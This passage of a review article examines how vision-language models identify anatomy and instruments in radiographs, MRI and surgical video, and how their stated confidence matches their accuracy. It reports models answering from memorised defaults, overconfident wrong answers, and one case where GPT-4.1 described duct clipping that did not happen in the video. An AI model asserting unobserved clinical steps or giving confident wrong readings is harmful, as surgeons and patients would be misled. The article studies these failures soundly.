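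Even the models that used the radiographs kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new radiograph required the opposite answer. They may have ignored the new radiograph or misread it. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because patients with a certain disease may be more likely to have tubes or other devices in the chest, and the model may have responded to these instead of the disease.

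### What happens when the radiograph is removed

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every radiograph with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and the smaller MedGemma answered questions about findings, they always answered no, the reverse of Gemini 3 Pro's bias towards disease. Gemma 4 declined to answer most questions when shown the cat, saying there was no chest. When it received no image, it declined every question about a finding.

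This experiment shows why accuracy without images is a poor measure of image use. The correct answer was no for 750 of the 1,852 questions about findings, so a model that always answers no would score about 40%. It would score 100% on a test in which no patient had the finding and 0% on one in which every patient had it. The score depends on the model's default answer and the mix of patients, not on what the model does with a real radiograph.

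In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) also swapped images, using small Qwen2.5-VL models. When they replaced each image with a similar one that had a different recorded answer, accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. This is weaker evidence than the radiograph swaps because the two recorded answers could be answers to different questions, so the original answer may sometimes have been correct for the new image too.

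Another of their results supports the idea that training can teach a model to answer from the text. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained further on medical questions with images. After the training, accuracy with images rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%, but accuracy without images rose from 34.5% to 54.8%.

### Radiologists and the most confident errors

Two radiologists answered 200 of the questions in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, half of them about patients who had the finding. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. A simple classifier that used only the image scored highest of the eight, and the best vision-language model, the smaller MedGemma, scored 71.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because they saw the images at 512 × 512 pixels while the models received them at 224 × 224.

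The three VLMs that used the radiographs did worse than the radiologists mostly on patients without the finding. They wrongly answered yes for 40% to 46% of these patients, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists. A test without such patients can reverse the ranking. On 80 other cases, all with the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering yes, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

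The researchers also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 29.8% of Gemma 4's correct answers, compared with 3.0% when they blacked out an equally large region in a corner. Its answers therefore depended partly on the area that showed the finding. Even the two radiologists changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers when the region was hidden, because the image often contained other evidence.

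To examine confident errors, Lotfinia and colleagues ranked wrong answers by the model's internal probability and drew 22 cases from the top quarter, 14 from Gemma 4 and 8 from the image classifier. Two radiologists assessed the likely cause of each. One considered 10 cases ambiguous and 3 clear model failures, while the other judged 9 ambiguous and 6 clear failures. They agreed on the cause in only 7 cases, little better than chance. Some confident errors may involve radiographs that are also difficult for people, but the evidence is too limited to say how many. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region, so high confidence did not indicate that a model had used the image.

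All the models in this study have open weights, so the results do not show how GPT, Gemini or Claude models would respond to the swaps. Anyone with access to those models could run the same test, because it requires only their answers.

### Reading a published anatomy score

The results of *Mirage* and the radiograph study affect how much a score on an anatomy test can show, though neither study measures how often models misname anatomy. The best tests repeat the same question with images that require different answers, as in the radiograph swap. Mayer and colleagues' pairs of typical and atypical images have this design, and the rotated and mirrored slices in MIRP work similarly. Poor results on these tests are therefore much better evidence that a model relies on memory than a high score without images would be.

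When a test lacks such pairs, it helps to know how a model scores without the images and how often the textbook answer is correct. Chen and colleagues' fixed central box is such a baseline for localisation. They did not report image-free accuracy for their questions about organs and abnormalities, but cropping the images lowered GPT-5.5's score, so the images must have affected its answers.

Numbered bones are harder to name from the question's text alone, because the text does not show which number marks which bone. A model could still recognise a wrist, recite its bones in textbook order and get some right if the numbers happen to follow that order. Researchers could check for this by shuffling the numbers on the same radiograph. A model reciting a memorised list would give the same names in the same order instead of changing its answers to match the new numbers.

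## Organs, ducts and instruments in surgical and endoscopic images

Radiographs and CT slices come in a few standard views, so a model can name much of what they show from memory. Views from a camera inside the body vary more. In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the camera enters the abdomen through a small cut, and the liver may be at the top of one frame, at the side of the next and then out of view. The frames also have no letter at the edge to mark the patient's right side.

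Tissues are also hard to tell apart. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Surgical Data* (Mayer, Rädsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that endoscopic images have poor contrast and that the organs overlap and lack sharp edges. Many organs are similar shades of pink, red or yellow, and blood, smoke, motion blur and instruments can obscure them. The visible anatomy changes as the surgeon cuts. A duct may be buried in fat early in the operation, so for many frames the correct answer is that the duct can't be identified yet.

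### Counting instruments and answering surgical questions

Mayer, Rädsch and colleagues, mainly at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, tested models' basic perception separately from their surgical knowledge. For perception, they used 10,040 frames, with the instruments outlined, from 30 videos of bowel operations. Software turned the outlines into 167,384 questions about the instruments' number, size, colour, depth and relative position, which a person can answer without medical training. The researchers gave these questions, and similar ones about everyday photographs, to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

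The models did about as well on the surgical images as on the photographs, and substantially worse than people on both. This is somewhat surprising, because the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL 7B represents surgical images quite differently from photographs. The questions were only about instruments, which are rigid, shiny and few in number, so the result does not show that the models can count or locate organs.

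To test surgical knowledge, the researchers used questions from existing datasets and included the possible answers in the prompt. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones. Scores fell as the questions became harder. Every model did only slightly better than chance on the hardest questions about gallbladder surgery and on a safety check for the same surgery.

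A lack of surgical knowledge probably explains part of the difficulty. Qwen2-VL comes in versions with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the two larger versions consistently did better than the smallest. All three use the same vision encoder, so the advantage must come from the rest of the model. Longer reasoning did not help. QVQ 72B, a reasoning model built on the largest version, did worse than both larger versions.

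Medical training did not help either. Mayer, Rädsch and colleagues compared three sizes of Mini-InternVL, a small open model, with medical versions of the same sizes and design. The medical versions consistently did worse, probably because their training data contained little surgery. A model trained on surgery can also do worse than a general-purpose one. In *SurgCheck* (2026), the surgical model EndoChat answered 18.2% of questions correctly without further training, compared with 28.1% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the wording of the questions gave fewer hints, the scores fell to 16.4% and 24.6%.

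### Landmarks in the colon and stomach

One of the Heidelberg datasets, Kvasir-VQA, contains images from gastroscopy and colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the stomach or the large bowel with a flexible camera. They use landmarks to work out where the camera is. One landmark is the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins. Reaching it shows that the camera has passed through the whole colon. If a model mistook another part of the bowel for the caecum, the examination could appear complete when it was not.

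On 2,000 of these images, the models again did worse on harder questions, and the reasoning model had no advantage. The published scores group the questions by difficulty, not by subject, so they do not show how often a model misnames a landmark. They suggest that the models have trouble with these images in general, but they are only weak evidence about anatomical misidentification.

### Which organs are visible

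Rau and colleagues, mainly at Stanford University, tested 11 models on 17 surgical tasks. For anatomy, they asked the models which of 11 structures, such as the liver, colon and ureter, were visible in each of 2,942 images from keyhole operations.

Most of the 11 structures are absent from any one image, so a model can get high accuracy by mostly answering "absent". Rau and colleagues therefore rely on F1, which does not count correct "absent" answers. It combines precision, the share of a model's "present" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of visible structures that the model reports. The table gives averages over the 11 structures.

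| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Med-Gemini | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| SurgVLP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

SurgVLP, like CLIP, scores how well captions match images, but it was trained on surgical videos. CLIP marked almost every structure as present in almost every image, and its accuracy was about 20%. A program that always answered "absent" would therefore be about 80% accurate, the same as GPT-4o, which had the highest accuracy in the table.

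F1 can mislead too. Med-Gemini had the highest F1, but it was only 0.02 ahead of CLIP, whose answers were nearly all yes. Rau and colleagues needed a cut-off to turn CLIP's and SurgVLP's scores into yes or no answers, and chose the one that gave the highest F1 on the test images. For a model that can barely tell the structures apart, that cut-off will tend to produce a yes almost every time.

Precision is the most relevant column for misidentification. Only 43% of the structures GPT-4o named were visible in the image. That is about twice the rate expected from random guessing, so it did get some information from the images. In one example, the image showed the abdominal wall and the small intestine, and GPT-4o answered "colon, small intestine". LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, listed 10 of the 11 structures for the same image.

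### Recognising instruments

GPT-4o did better with instruments. On Cholec80, a collection of gallbladder operations, it had an F1 of 0.46 for recognising which of seven instruments were present, compared with 0.31 for the next-best models. On HeiChole, a similar collection from Heidelberg, it scored 0.34, while a supervised system trained on labelled images for this task alone scored 0.62.

The supervised system had an advantage because its training and test images came from the same collection. Rau and colleagues also trained a supervised network on Cholec80, which comes from Strasbourg, and tested it on HeiChole, where it did worse than GPT-4o, which had no training for the task. A hospital that buys a supervised system is often in this second situation, because the system was trained on other hospitals' images.

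Adding labelled examples to the prompt often helped. Rau and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro one, three or five example images per category before the test image. On Cholec80, Gemini's F1 for recognising instruments at least doubled. With five examples per category, the better of the two models scored up to 58% higher than the supervised network from the other hospital.

But examples lowered the scores for drawing boxes around instruments to almost zero. Rau and colleagues suspect that the models repeated the coordinates in the examples without interpreting them. The boxes around organs did not improve with examples either. Examples seem to help a model match names to appearances, but not mark positions.

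### The right box with the wrong name

Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026), in *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, recorded models' errors in locating instruments separately from their errors in naming them. They tested three small open models on 1,125 frames from robotic prostate operations. The frames showed 2,861 instruments of seven types, and the prompt listed these types and asked for the name and bounding box of each instrument. A box counted as correctly placed if its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box was at least 0.5.

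LLaVA1.5 named all seven instrument types in every frame, and at least two were wrong each time because no frame contained more than five instruments. InternVL3.5 missed 2,623 of the 2,861 instruments. Qwen2.5-VL performed best of the three, and the table shows its errors before and after further training on 2,324 frames from other operations in the same dataset.

| Error by Qwen2.5-VL | Before training | After training |
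|---|---|---|
| Instrument missed | 1,170 | 329 |
| Box fits, wrong name | 1,313 | 249 |
| Right name, loose box | 229 | 140 |
| Wrong name and loose box | 471 | 81 |
| Box on the background | 337 | 133 |

Before training, well-placed boxes with the wrong name were almost six times as common as loose boxes with the right name. On CT and MRI, loose boxes were common even when GPT-5.5 identified the correct side. The difference makes sense because a metal instrument stands out from the tissue around it, but two kinds of forceps look much alike. A user who checked only whether the box was on an instrument would miss most of these errors.

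Larger models make the same mistake. *MedGRPO* (Su, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) shows a video with a box around a grasper that is holding the gallbladder out of the way. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the grasper an electrocautery hook, a tool that cuts with heat, and so wrongly described it as separating the gallbladder from the liver.

Later tests mostly cover smaller commercial models. In *How to "train" a surgeon?* (November 2026), GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 22.8 out of 100 for recognising instruments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 18.2. When the models had to identify the instrument, its action and the tissue it was acting on, the scores fell to 1.6 and 2.9. Su and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on locating instruments in video, where its mean IoU was 0.004.

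None of these tests includes GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra located structures on three-dimensional scans much better than other general-purpose models, so it may also do better on surgical images.

### The cystic duct and the common bile duct

Many surgical datasets come from gallbladder removal, an operation in which misidentifying a structure can have serious consequences. The gallbladder lies under the liver and stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. Below where the two ducts join, the main duct is called the common bile duct.

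To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder with blood. The common bile duct must stay intact because it carries bile to the intestine. But the two ducts have a similar colour and lie close together, and fat or inflamed tissue often covers them.

Surgeons use a check called the critical view of safety, which Strasberg and colleagues introduced in 1995. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, give its three criteria:

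1. The surgeon has cleared the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the main bile duct, of fat and fibrous tissue.
2. The lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the cystic plate, the surface that attaches it to the liver.
3. Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

This check lets the surgeon identify the cystic duct by its connection to the gallbladder rather than by its appearance. If the area is clear and only two structures enter the gallbladder, they should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The common bile duct does not enter the gallbladder, so a surgeon who has mistaken it for the cystic duct should be unable to meet the third criterion.

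### How surgeons confuse the ducts

Experienced surgeons also misidentify this anatomy. Way and colleagues (2003) analyzed 252 bile duct injuries using operation records and 22 videotapes, as described in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026). In 97% of the cases, the primary cause was a visual illusion that made the surgeon mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Poor technical skill accounted for only 3%, so in most cases the surgeon made the intended cut on the wrong duct.

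The 97% is the share of bile duct injuries that involved an illusion, so it cannot be compared with a model's error rate. These injuries are rare, and an error rate for surgeons would measure how often they confused the ducts across all operations, including those that went well. The analysis does show that a trained person can misidentify anatomy without realising it, even with a live view and a camera they can move.

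Guidelines recommend the critical view to prevent this error, but surgeons often do not achieve it. Mascagni and colleagues cite video audits in which only 9% to 16% of operations met the criteria. Xiang and colleagues add that surgeons often believe they have achieved the view when reviewers of the video disagree. An independent check could therefore be useful if it does not make the same mistake.

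### Models that score the critical view

Su and colleagues asked models to score each criterion from 0 to 2 on short videos. In one case, the experts gave 1 for the two structures, 0 for the cystic plate and 1 for the hepatocystic triangle, so no criterion was fully met. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave 2 for all three. The prompt asked only for scores, which left the models no obvious place to express doubt. A surgeon who trusted either model's scores would have believed it was safe to clip.

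GPT-4.1's accuracy on the critical view was only 1.8%. Random guessing would get about 33% if each criterion counted separately, or 3.7% if all three scores had to be right, so GPT-4.1 did worse than chance either way. This suggests a consistent bias, and Su and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently overestimated the scores. Later models did better but still poorly, with GPT-5.4 at 16.4% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 24.2%.

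Further training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 10.5% to 89.4%. But in the example above, the trained model gave 0, 0 and 0, which was also wrong on two criteria. Trained versions of two other Qwen models reached almost exactly 90%. The models may have learned that 0 is usually the correct score. Comparing them with a program that always answers 0 would show how much more they had learned.

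In the Stanford tests, GPT-4o had the opposite bias to GPT-4.1. Rau and colleagues asked whether each criterion was met in 3,590 images from American hospitals, and GPT-4o almost always answered no. It recognised only 3% of the criteria that were met, but its accuracy was 71% because about 70% of the criteria were not met. SurgVLP answered yes essentially every time and had an accuracy of 30% and an F1 of 0.45.

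On these images, a program that always said yes would get the same F1 as SurgVLP and CLIP. The results therefore do not support Rau and colleagues' conclusion that these two models are better than models such as GPT-4o at detecting the subtle visual differences in this task. Worked examples more than tripled the F1 of GPT-4o and Gemini on the critical view, but the same problem affects this gain, because a model that almost never says yes can raise its F1 considerably just by saying yes more often.

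*How to "train" a surgeon?* reports both accuracy and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, so this kind of constant answer is easy to spot. Three open models each scored 71.2% on the critical view, with a kappa of 0. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6% and 17.0%, with kappas close to zero or slightly negative. The 55-point gap in accuracy therefore reflects different default answers rather than any difference in ability to judge the view.

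A model can also describe ducts that are not in the picture. Su and colleagues show a video from the end of an operation, in which the surgeon puts the removed gallbladder into a bag and pulls it out. GPT-4.1 wrote that the surgeon isolates the cystic duct and artery and clips them before cutting. These steps are typical of a gallbladder removal but did not happen in this video. An operation report that included the sentence would record a safety step that the model had not observed.

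### When to withhold confirmation

A system that checks the critical view could prompt the surgeon to keep verifying whenever the risk of a wrong confirmation is too high. Xiang and colleagues developed a method for deciding when to do this. They used purpose-built recognition software, not a VLM, to estimate every second how likely each criterion is to be met.

Their data come from 1,000 videos of the 90 seconds before the surgeon placed the first clip, recorded at 54 institutions in 24 countries. Three experts rated each video, and a video counted as sufficient if a majority marked each criterion as met. Xiang and colleagues call an insufficient video disputed if one of the three experts marked all the criteria as met. Of the 700 videos used for development, 495 were insufficient, and 135 of those (27%) were disputed.

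The usual approach is to choose a threshold at which the system wrongly confirms at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. But the average can hide a much higher error rate on disputed videos. If *d* is the disputed share of the insufficient videos, then

disputed error rate = (overall error rate − (1 − *d*) × clear error rate) / *d*

where the clear error rate is the rate on videos that none of the three experts considered sufficient. With *d* = 0.27, an overall rate of 10% and a clear rate of 6%, the disputed rate is about 21%. Suppose that better software halves the clear rate to 3%. If the threshold is reset so that the overall rate stays at 10%, the disputed rate rises to about 29%. More accurate software can therefore make more errors on the cases that experts find hardest to judge.

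To prevent this, Xiang and colleagues set the threshold in three steps:

1. They start with a threshold so strict that the system confirms almost nothing, and lower it gradually.
2. At each level, they count the wrong confirmations separately for all insufficient videos, for disputed ones, and for the larger groups of videos from the same country or equipment maker. They also count confirmations that come before the experts could see all the criteria.
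3. They stop at the lowest threshold for which a statistical test still indicates, with 90% confidence, that every one of these error rates is at most 10%.

Each group needs at least 22 videos, because even with no errors, a group of *n* videos passes the test only if 0.9^*n* is at most 0.1. The experts' disagreement is needed only to set the threshold, so the system does not have to identify disputed cases during an operation.

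Xiang and colleagues fixed both thresholds in advance and then tested them once on the remaining 300 videos:

| Result on the test videos | Usual threshold | Risk-controlled threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient videos wrongly confirmed | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| Disputed videos wrongly confirmed | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
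| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The usual threshold met its target error rate on average, but it was wrong twice as often on disputed videos. Five of the eight errors on disputed videos involved the third criterion, that only two structures enter the gallbladder, which is the criterion most directly related to confusing the ducts. The risk-controlled threshold made fewer errors, but 39 disputed videos are too few to prove that its error rate on them is below 10%. The true rate could be as high as about 15%.

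The last row is the main reason for caution. Nearly half of the confirmations were wrong at either threshold, because only 62 of the 300 videos were sufficient and the system confirmed few of those. Limiting how often the system confirms insufficient videos does not guarantee that a given confirmation is likely to be right. Xiang and colleagues describe a confirmation as a second check that should prompt the surgeon to check too, but no surgeon used the system in their tests.

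The same method could set a threshold for a VLM, since it works with any numerical score, including the model's stated confidence. But it cannot make a poor score more informative. If a model gives similar scores to good and bad views, as the near-zero kappas suggest, a threshold strict enough to limit errors would confirm almost nothing.

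## Stated confidence when the answer is wrong

A threshold on stated confidence can catch errors only if a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Researchers report this difference less often than calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

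### How researchers measure calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups with similar stated confidence, such as 90% to 100%, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share of right answers − mean confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, *n* is the number of answers in a group, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model names 20 bones. It states 95% confidence for ten of them and 65% for the other ten, and gets six right in each group. The gaps are 0.35 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20.

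If the model had stated 60% for all 20 bones, its ECE would have been 0, the best possible value. Eight names would still be wrong, and a user could not tell which. A low ECE therefore does not mean that a confidence threshold will separate correct names from wrong ones.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum before averaging, and one at 65% adds 0.42. The answers for the 20 bones have a Brier score of 0.30. A model that stated 50% confidence every time would score 0.25 however many answers it got right, so a score above 0.25 is worse than stating no useful confidence.

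Some researchers calculate these measures differently. Scale Labs, which ranks models on the general-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam, squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. This method gives a calibration error of 0.25 for the bones instead of 0.20, so calibration errors from different tests are not always comparable.

### Six small models on brain MRI

Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, measured stated confidence on 4,102 images. Most were brain MRI slices from 150 people with a glioma (a type of brain tumour) and 100 healthy volunteers. The other 70 images were controls, either ordinary photographs or random noise. The researchers took the correct answers from scan records, the way they had cut each slice, and tumour outlines that experts had already drawn.

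Six small open models had to answer five multiple-choice questions: which MRI sequence (scanner setting) produced the image, which plane it showed, whether it showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible, and which side any lesion was on. They also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. A wrong answer counted as a confident error if the stated confidence was at least 80.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence on wrong answers | Confident errors as a share of all answers | Confident errors as a share of wrong answers |
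|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 0.31 | 0.97 | 33.0% | 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 0.38 | 0.95 | 42.8% | 100% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 42.6% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 0.27 | 0.82 | 36.0% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 46.2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 0.36 | 0.84 | 35.7% | 73% |

The last column follows from the others. Gemma-4-12B was wrong on 33.0% of its answers and confidently wrong on 33.0%, so practically all of its errors were confident. It had the fewest confident errors only because it made the fewest errors.

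The models were at most slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, which for Gemma-4-12B is 0.670 + 0.307 = 0.977. Its mean confidence was 0.968 on wrong answers, so its mean confidence on right answers was at most about 0.98. For the other models, mean confidence was at most about 6 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

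The Brier scores, from 0.31 to 0.41, are just as poor. All six models would have scored better by stating 50% for every answer.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy does not necessarily make a model's confidence more reliable. Their conclusion is fair, but it depends mainly on Gemma-4-12B, which also differs from the other models in having no separate vision encoder. MedGemma-4B, a medically trained version of Gemma-3-4B, detected tumours better than the original but was slightly more confident when wrong.

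### The side of the lesion

For each question, the researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each possible correct answer. This corrects for some answers being more common than others. No tumour was visible in 3,118 of the 3,958 images they could score for tumour visibility, so a model that always answered "no" would be 79% accurate. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, because it would be right on every image without a tumour and wrong on every image with one.

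The models identified the side of the lesion with balanced accuracies of 0.23 to 0.35, where guessing among "left", "right", "bilateral" and "none" would give 0.25. Five of the six also did poorly at naming the plane, scoring 0.33 to 0.48 where guessing would give 0.33, while Gemma-4-12B scored 0.74. All the general-purpose models did well at telling a brain from something else, scoring at least 0.91.

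A model that always answered "none" would score exactly 0.25 without naming a side, so a score near 0.25 doesn't necessarily mean that a model swapped left and right. The audit therefore gives no rate of side swaps to compare with those from the box-drawing tests.

The scoring also makes the question harder than it sounds. The correct side is the side in the displayed slice, so a model that used the patient's left and right would be marked wrong on slices in the radiological convention. It would still get "bilateral" and "none" right, and would score 0.50 if it detected every lesion. None of the models came close to 0.50, so confusion between the patient's side and the image's side cannot fully explain their scores. The set also includes sagittal slices, which don't show the left and right sides of the brain next to each other. If the side question covered those slices, some of its answers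 could not be seen in the image.

Confidence figures for the side question alone would be more useful here than the pooled ones. But nearly all errors by Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B were confident, so their errors about the side must have been too.

These results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters that were given single slices rather than whole scans. They are not evidence about GPT, Claude or the large Gemini models.

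### Radiology's Last Exam

Larger models have taken a different test, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. It tests diagnosis, so it measures how well models identify anatomy only indirectly. A model can give the wrong diagnosis because it misidentified the organ or because it identified the organ correctly but misjudged the disease.

The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 difficult cases, each with one image. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. The models gave every wrong answer without expressing doubt, but only because the prompt told them to give just a diagnosis, with no "uncertainty statements".

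The researchers also read GPT-5's reasoning and found some anatomical errors. In one case, GPT-5 correctly described a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the right atrium, a chamber of the heart. In another, it missed an inflamed appendix and diagnosed a different bowel disease. Two months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the same group reported that Gemini 3 Pro located that appendix correctly. Its overall score was 51% in Google's web interface and 57% through the programming interface.

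Whether Gemini 3 Pro overtook the trainees is less clear than the title suggests. In the original paper, the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs, which works out to about 56% over the 50 cases, not 45%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives the published 30%.

RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, tests confidence directly on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models had to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could say "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns the full 10 points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, for a maximum of 2,000 points.

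Suppose the image shows appendicitis. A model that answers "appendicitis" with full confidence gets 10 points, and one that answers "Crohn disease" with full confidence loses 10. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a fully confident answer is worth on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.5. A model that is right half the time and always fully confident would end up with about zero points.

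The radiologists scored 988.7, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5 once confidence was counted. Very different sets of answers can produce the same total. Someone who answered 76 cases correctly with full confidence and said "I don't know" to the other 124 would score 760, and so would someone who answered all 200 with full confidence and got 62 wrong.

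The Decoder also reports that several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight and medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had said "I don't know" more often.

The radiologists got only about half of the available points, and doctors can also be overconfident on hard cases. The Hebrew news article *80% confidence, only 37% success* (Gueta, 2026) reports on research at the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital. On difficult radiographs, the professionals' share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37%, but their confidence stayed very high.

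Part of this apparent overconfidence comes from choosing hard cases. A doctor who is right 80% of the time in ordinary work, and reports 80% confidence, will look overconfident on a set of cases that people get wrong. The same applies to models. The gap between models and radiologists on the same cases is therefore better evidence than either score alone.

### Why models guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the best strategy is never to abstain (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025). A model that guesses at random among five options averages 0.2 points per question, instead of the zero it would get by abstaining.

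This kind of grading is very common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight widely cited tests that use it, including Humanity's Last Exam. Scale Labs publishes calibration errors for that exam but ranks the models by accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the main leaderboards and finds that only WildBench gives credit for expressing uncertainty, and that the credit is minimal.

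A penalty changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and a right one earns 1, answering pays only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

RadLE 2.0 uses *k* = 1 for fully confident answers, which sets the threshold at 50%. The penalty for a wrong answer would have to be 9 points to make a model answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

The same incentive affects training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that most successful reasoning models get a reward only for being right. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model could justify, and a wrong answer is treated the same whether the model states 95% or 30% confidence. The paper links this kind of reward to worse calibration and more wrong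 answers on other kinds of question.

Its proposed remedy subtracts a Brier score from the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 95% confidence now costs 0.90, while one at 30% costs 0.09. On average, the reward is highest when *q* equals the true probability *p* of being right, and it is then *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model still does best by choosing its most likely answer.

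This should make stated confidence more accurate but would not make a model abstain, because even a guess honestly rated at 10% confidence has a slightly positive reward. A user would get a doubtful name for a bone with a low confidence score beside it. The paper covers language models, so its results may not apply to scans.

Incentives to guess probably explain why models so rarely say "I don't know". Mayer and colleagues, for example, found that models chose "Unsure" on only about 2.5% of images of atypical anatomy. But these incentives don't explain every confident error. A model that reports five fingers on a six-fingered hand may assign a high probability to "five" because of its anatomical prior. A penalty for guessing would then do little to prevent the error, because the model isn't guessing.

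### Asking for confidence and recalibrating it

Discarding a model's answers below a confidence threshold leaves those cases unanswered, while only asking for its confidence does not. In the brain MRI audit, a threshold of 80 would have removed almost none of Gemma-4-12B's errors.

The threshold would have worked best on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where 12.9% of all answers were wrong and had confidence below 80. Even if every right answer had been above the threshold, removing those errors would have raised accuracy only from 51.4% to 59.0%. The model probably also gave some right answers with confidence below 80, so the threshold would have left more cases unanswered and improved accuracy less.

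Recalibration replaces the model's stated confidence with its past accuracy at that confidence level. If answers at 97% confidence were right 67% of the time, the software would show 67%. This also leaves every case answered and gives users a much better idea of how far to trust the model overall. But it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same stated confidence. If nearly all of Gemma-4-12B's answers moved from about 97% to about 67%, an 80% threshold would leave almost every case unanswered.

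A single correction would also not suit every question. Gemma-4-12B was almost always right about whether an image showed a brain but close to chance about which side the lesion was on, so 67% would be too low for the first answer and too high for the second. Separate corrections for each kind of question would help, but they need enough cases with known answers.

In Mayer and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was far less accurate on atypical anatomy than on typical anatomy. Correcting its stated confidence using results from ordinary patients would still leave the figure too high for rare anatomy, such as a horseshoe kidney, because the software can't identify those patients beforehand and would show the same figure for everyone.

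### Repeating the question

Another approach ignores stated confidence and asks the same question several times. If a model names a bone as the capitate in one run and the lunate in the next, at least one answer is wrong. Discrete semantic entropy puts a number on this disagreement. Software groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers of "lunate" give an entropy of 0. Nine of "lunate" and one of "capitate" give 0.47, and five of each give 1.

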